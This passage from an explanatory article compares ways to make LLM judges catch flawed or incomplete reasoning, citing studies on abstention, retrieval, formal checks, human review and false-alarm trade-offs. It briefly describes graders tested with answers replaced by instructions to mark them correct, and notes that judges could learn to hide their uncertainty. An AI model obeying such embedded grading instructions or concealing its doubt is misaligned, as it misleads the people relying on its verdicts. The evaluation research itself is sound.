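A judge also cannot quote a missing step. It could quote the lines on either side of the gap, which would at least show a reader where to look, but this is untested. Requiring quotations can make a judge too strict, as it did with Li and colleagues' jury.

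### Offering "cannot decide"

Judges given the option to abstain use it, but not as often as they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges factual claims and evidence collected by human annotators. One test used 150 claims with conflicting evidence. When a panel of three models could choose only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", it gave a definite verdict on 88.7% of them. When the prompt added "conflicting" as a fourth option, with detailed instructions and three examples, the rate fell to 18.7%.

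The instructions and examples affected the results, as did the option itself. Four newer judges gave definite verdicts on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims when the prompt only named the options, and on 21 to 48% when it included the full instructions. Such prompts don't always help. Madiraju's ANSWER, ASK or REJECT labels made a small model less accurate.

Judging claims with missing evidence is closer to judging reasoning with missing steps. On 35 claims with too little evidence to settle them, GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a definite verdict on three, Claude Sonnet 5 on seven and gpt-oss-120b on ten.

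Xu also had the judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a definite verdict on 27 of the conflicting claims, even though it had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of them. DeepSeek-R1 similarly identified that a number was missing and answered anyway. This suggests that a list works best when a fixed rule, as in the clinical pipeline, turns it into a verdict that the judge cannot overrule.

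An uncertain judge could also look for more information. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a small judge model called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. After reading search results, it correctly named Johnny Depp as the actor. Errors remained when the search went off topic, the results lacked the evidence or the judge misread them. A web search can't show what a pupil did between two lines of working, so the equivalent remedy would be to ask the pupil.

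### Hiding the reference answer

A judge can use a reference answer to fill gaps in a student's work. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' answers to science questions with text such as "solution" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, rejected more than 90% of these replacements. In some of the failures, the whole answer was a word like "solution" and the model reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer.

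Hiding the reference would prevent this, but in Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, judges caught many more wrong answers when they had a true reference answer. One compromise is to have the judge assess the reasoning without the reference, record its verdict, and then compare the final answer with the reference in a separate step. This is sensible but untested, and it wouldn't stop the judge from solving the problem itself and approving bad reasoning that reaches the same answer, as many of Sun and colleagues' judges did.

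### Formal checking

A proof checker doesn't accept unjustified steps, and LogicGraph's verifier agreed with human annotators on almost every step. But using one requires translating the reasoning into formal language, and the translation can be wrong. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a judge on about 1,500 mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The judge was right about whether the translation was faithful to the original in 84.5% of cases.

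Lean proved 47 of the translated statements false or contradictory. Nearly all of these were bad translations, but the judge had already flagged 40 of the 47. Adding the formal evidence to the judge's prompt left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%. Letting the evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts, five for the better. Formal evidence is therefore worth using where it exists, but most bad translations in this test were not provably false.

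Even a perfect check that 14 × 3 − 6 = 36 can't show a marker that the pupil worked it out that way.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Deng and colleagues also ran their judge ten times on each student answer and kept the grade only if enough runs agreed. People would grade the remaining answers. The table compares the loosest and strictest thresholds.

| Grading scheme | Agreement required | Answers the model graded | Accuracy on those answers |
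|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Accuracy rose, but with five categories the strictest threshold sends 46 of every 100 answers to people, and about 19 of the remaining 54 still get the wrong grade. The figures also imply that the model had graded about 53% of the additional withheld answers correctly, so people would spend much of their time confirming correct grades.

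Agreement is a weak guide because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In Xu's panel, all three models agreed in 14 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly gave a definite verdict on conflicting evidence. The models' stated confidence was not much better; requiring it to average at least 90% reduced definite verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.7%, but accuracy on clear-cut claims fell from 78% to 65%.

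People often overlook missing steps too, so it might help to give reviewers the list of required steps, but this is also untested.

### Warning signs in the explanation

A judge's explanation may be a better guide to whether its label is right than its stated confidence. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues used 30,300 labels that four models had given to teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons. The labels described teaching moves, such as restating a pupil's words or pressing for reasons, and came with short explanations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words of the explanation alone, whether the label matched the human experts' label.

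The classifier had an F1 score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 81.1%. If the F1 score was calculated for the "correct" category, as the set-up suggests, the published figures imply that the classifier caught about 76% of wrong labels and wrongly rejected about 15% of right ones. That would make it a useful filter that takes very little compute to run, though training it requires thousands of human labels.

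Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer and contained more words such as "might", "could" and "think". Explanations of correct ones used "because" and "therefore" more often. Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedging as a sign of the model's own uncertainty, but in their main example the model is repeating a teacher's point that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", so the doubt comes from the lesson rather than the model. Penalising judges for hedging would also be a bad idea, because they could learn to drop "probably" from their guesses, and readers would lose a useful warning.

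The method performed worst on the labels where over-inference is most likely. Even with a separate classifier for each label, F1 was only 0.48 on pressing for reasons and 0.46 on getting pupils to relate to each other's ideas. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were also harder to detect than those by GPT-5 or o3.

### How many false alarms is a flaw worth?

Most of these remedies can make a judge stricter, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common flaws are. Suppose again that 5% of 1,000 solutions are flawed. A lenient judge catches 60% of the flaws with a false-alarm rate of 4%, while a stricter judge catches 90% with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

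| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 30 | 45 |
| Flaws missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 38 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 44% | 19% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 94.2% | 80.5% |

The stricter judge catches 15 more flaws but raises 152 more false alarms, about ten for each extra flaw. At five minutes each, a teacher would need almost 14 hours to check the 167 additional flags. That much checking may be reasonable to catch a missing drug allergy, but probably not to catch a skipped line of arithmetic. If half the solutions were flawed, the stricter judge would catch 150 more flaws and raise only 80 more false alarms.

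The stricter judge has higher balanced accuracy, but the lenient one gets a larger share of its verdicts right. A judge that passed everything would get 95% right, more than either. It is therefore better to decide first how many false alarms people can handle, and then compare how many flaws each judge catches within that limit.

Reasoning before answering can work well on average but badly when false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) compared models that reasoned before classifying a text with the same models answering directly. The models had to detect unsafe texts and answers that the source documents did not support. The researchers used the probability the model gave to its final label as a score, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts or supported answers would be wrongly flagged.

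For one model trained to detect unsupported answers, reasoning raised accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%. But with false alarms limited to 1%, reasoning lowered the share of unsupported answers the model caught from 46.5% to 35.4%. For a model trained to detect unsafe text, reasoning lowered the share of unsafe text caught from 40.0% to 13.8%.

This seems to happen because reasoning makes models very confident even when they are wrong. One harmless request was for a video script about making money with AI tools. The model at first gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised this to 99% after considering scams that weren't in the request. When a model is as confident in its false alarms as in its correct ones, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each, but required running the model twice.

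Chegini and colleagues tested fairly small open models, and the clinical study shows that reasoning doesn't always hurt under a strict limit. On that study's test pairs, the model with the long prompt caught 10.3% of incomplete notes with 9.6% false alarms when it could not reason, and 32.1% with 2.1% false alarms when it had a large reasoning budget. One likely explanation is that the prompt required the model to list the facts and check each one, which takes room to write out.
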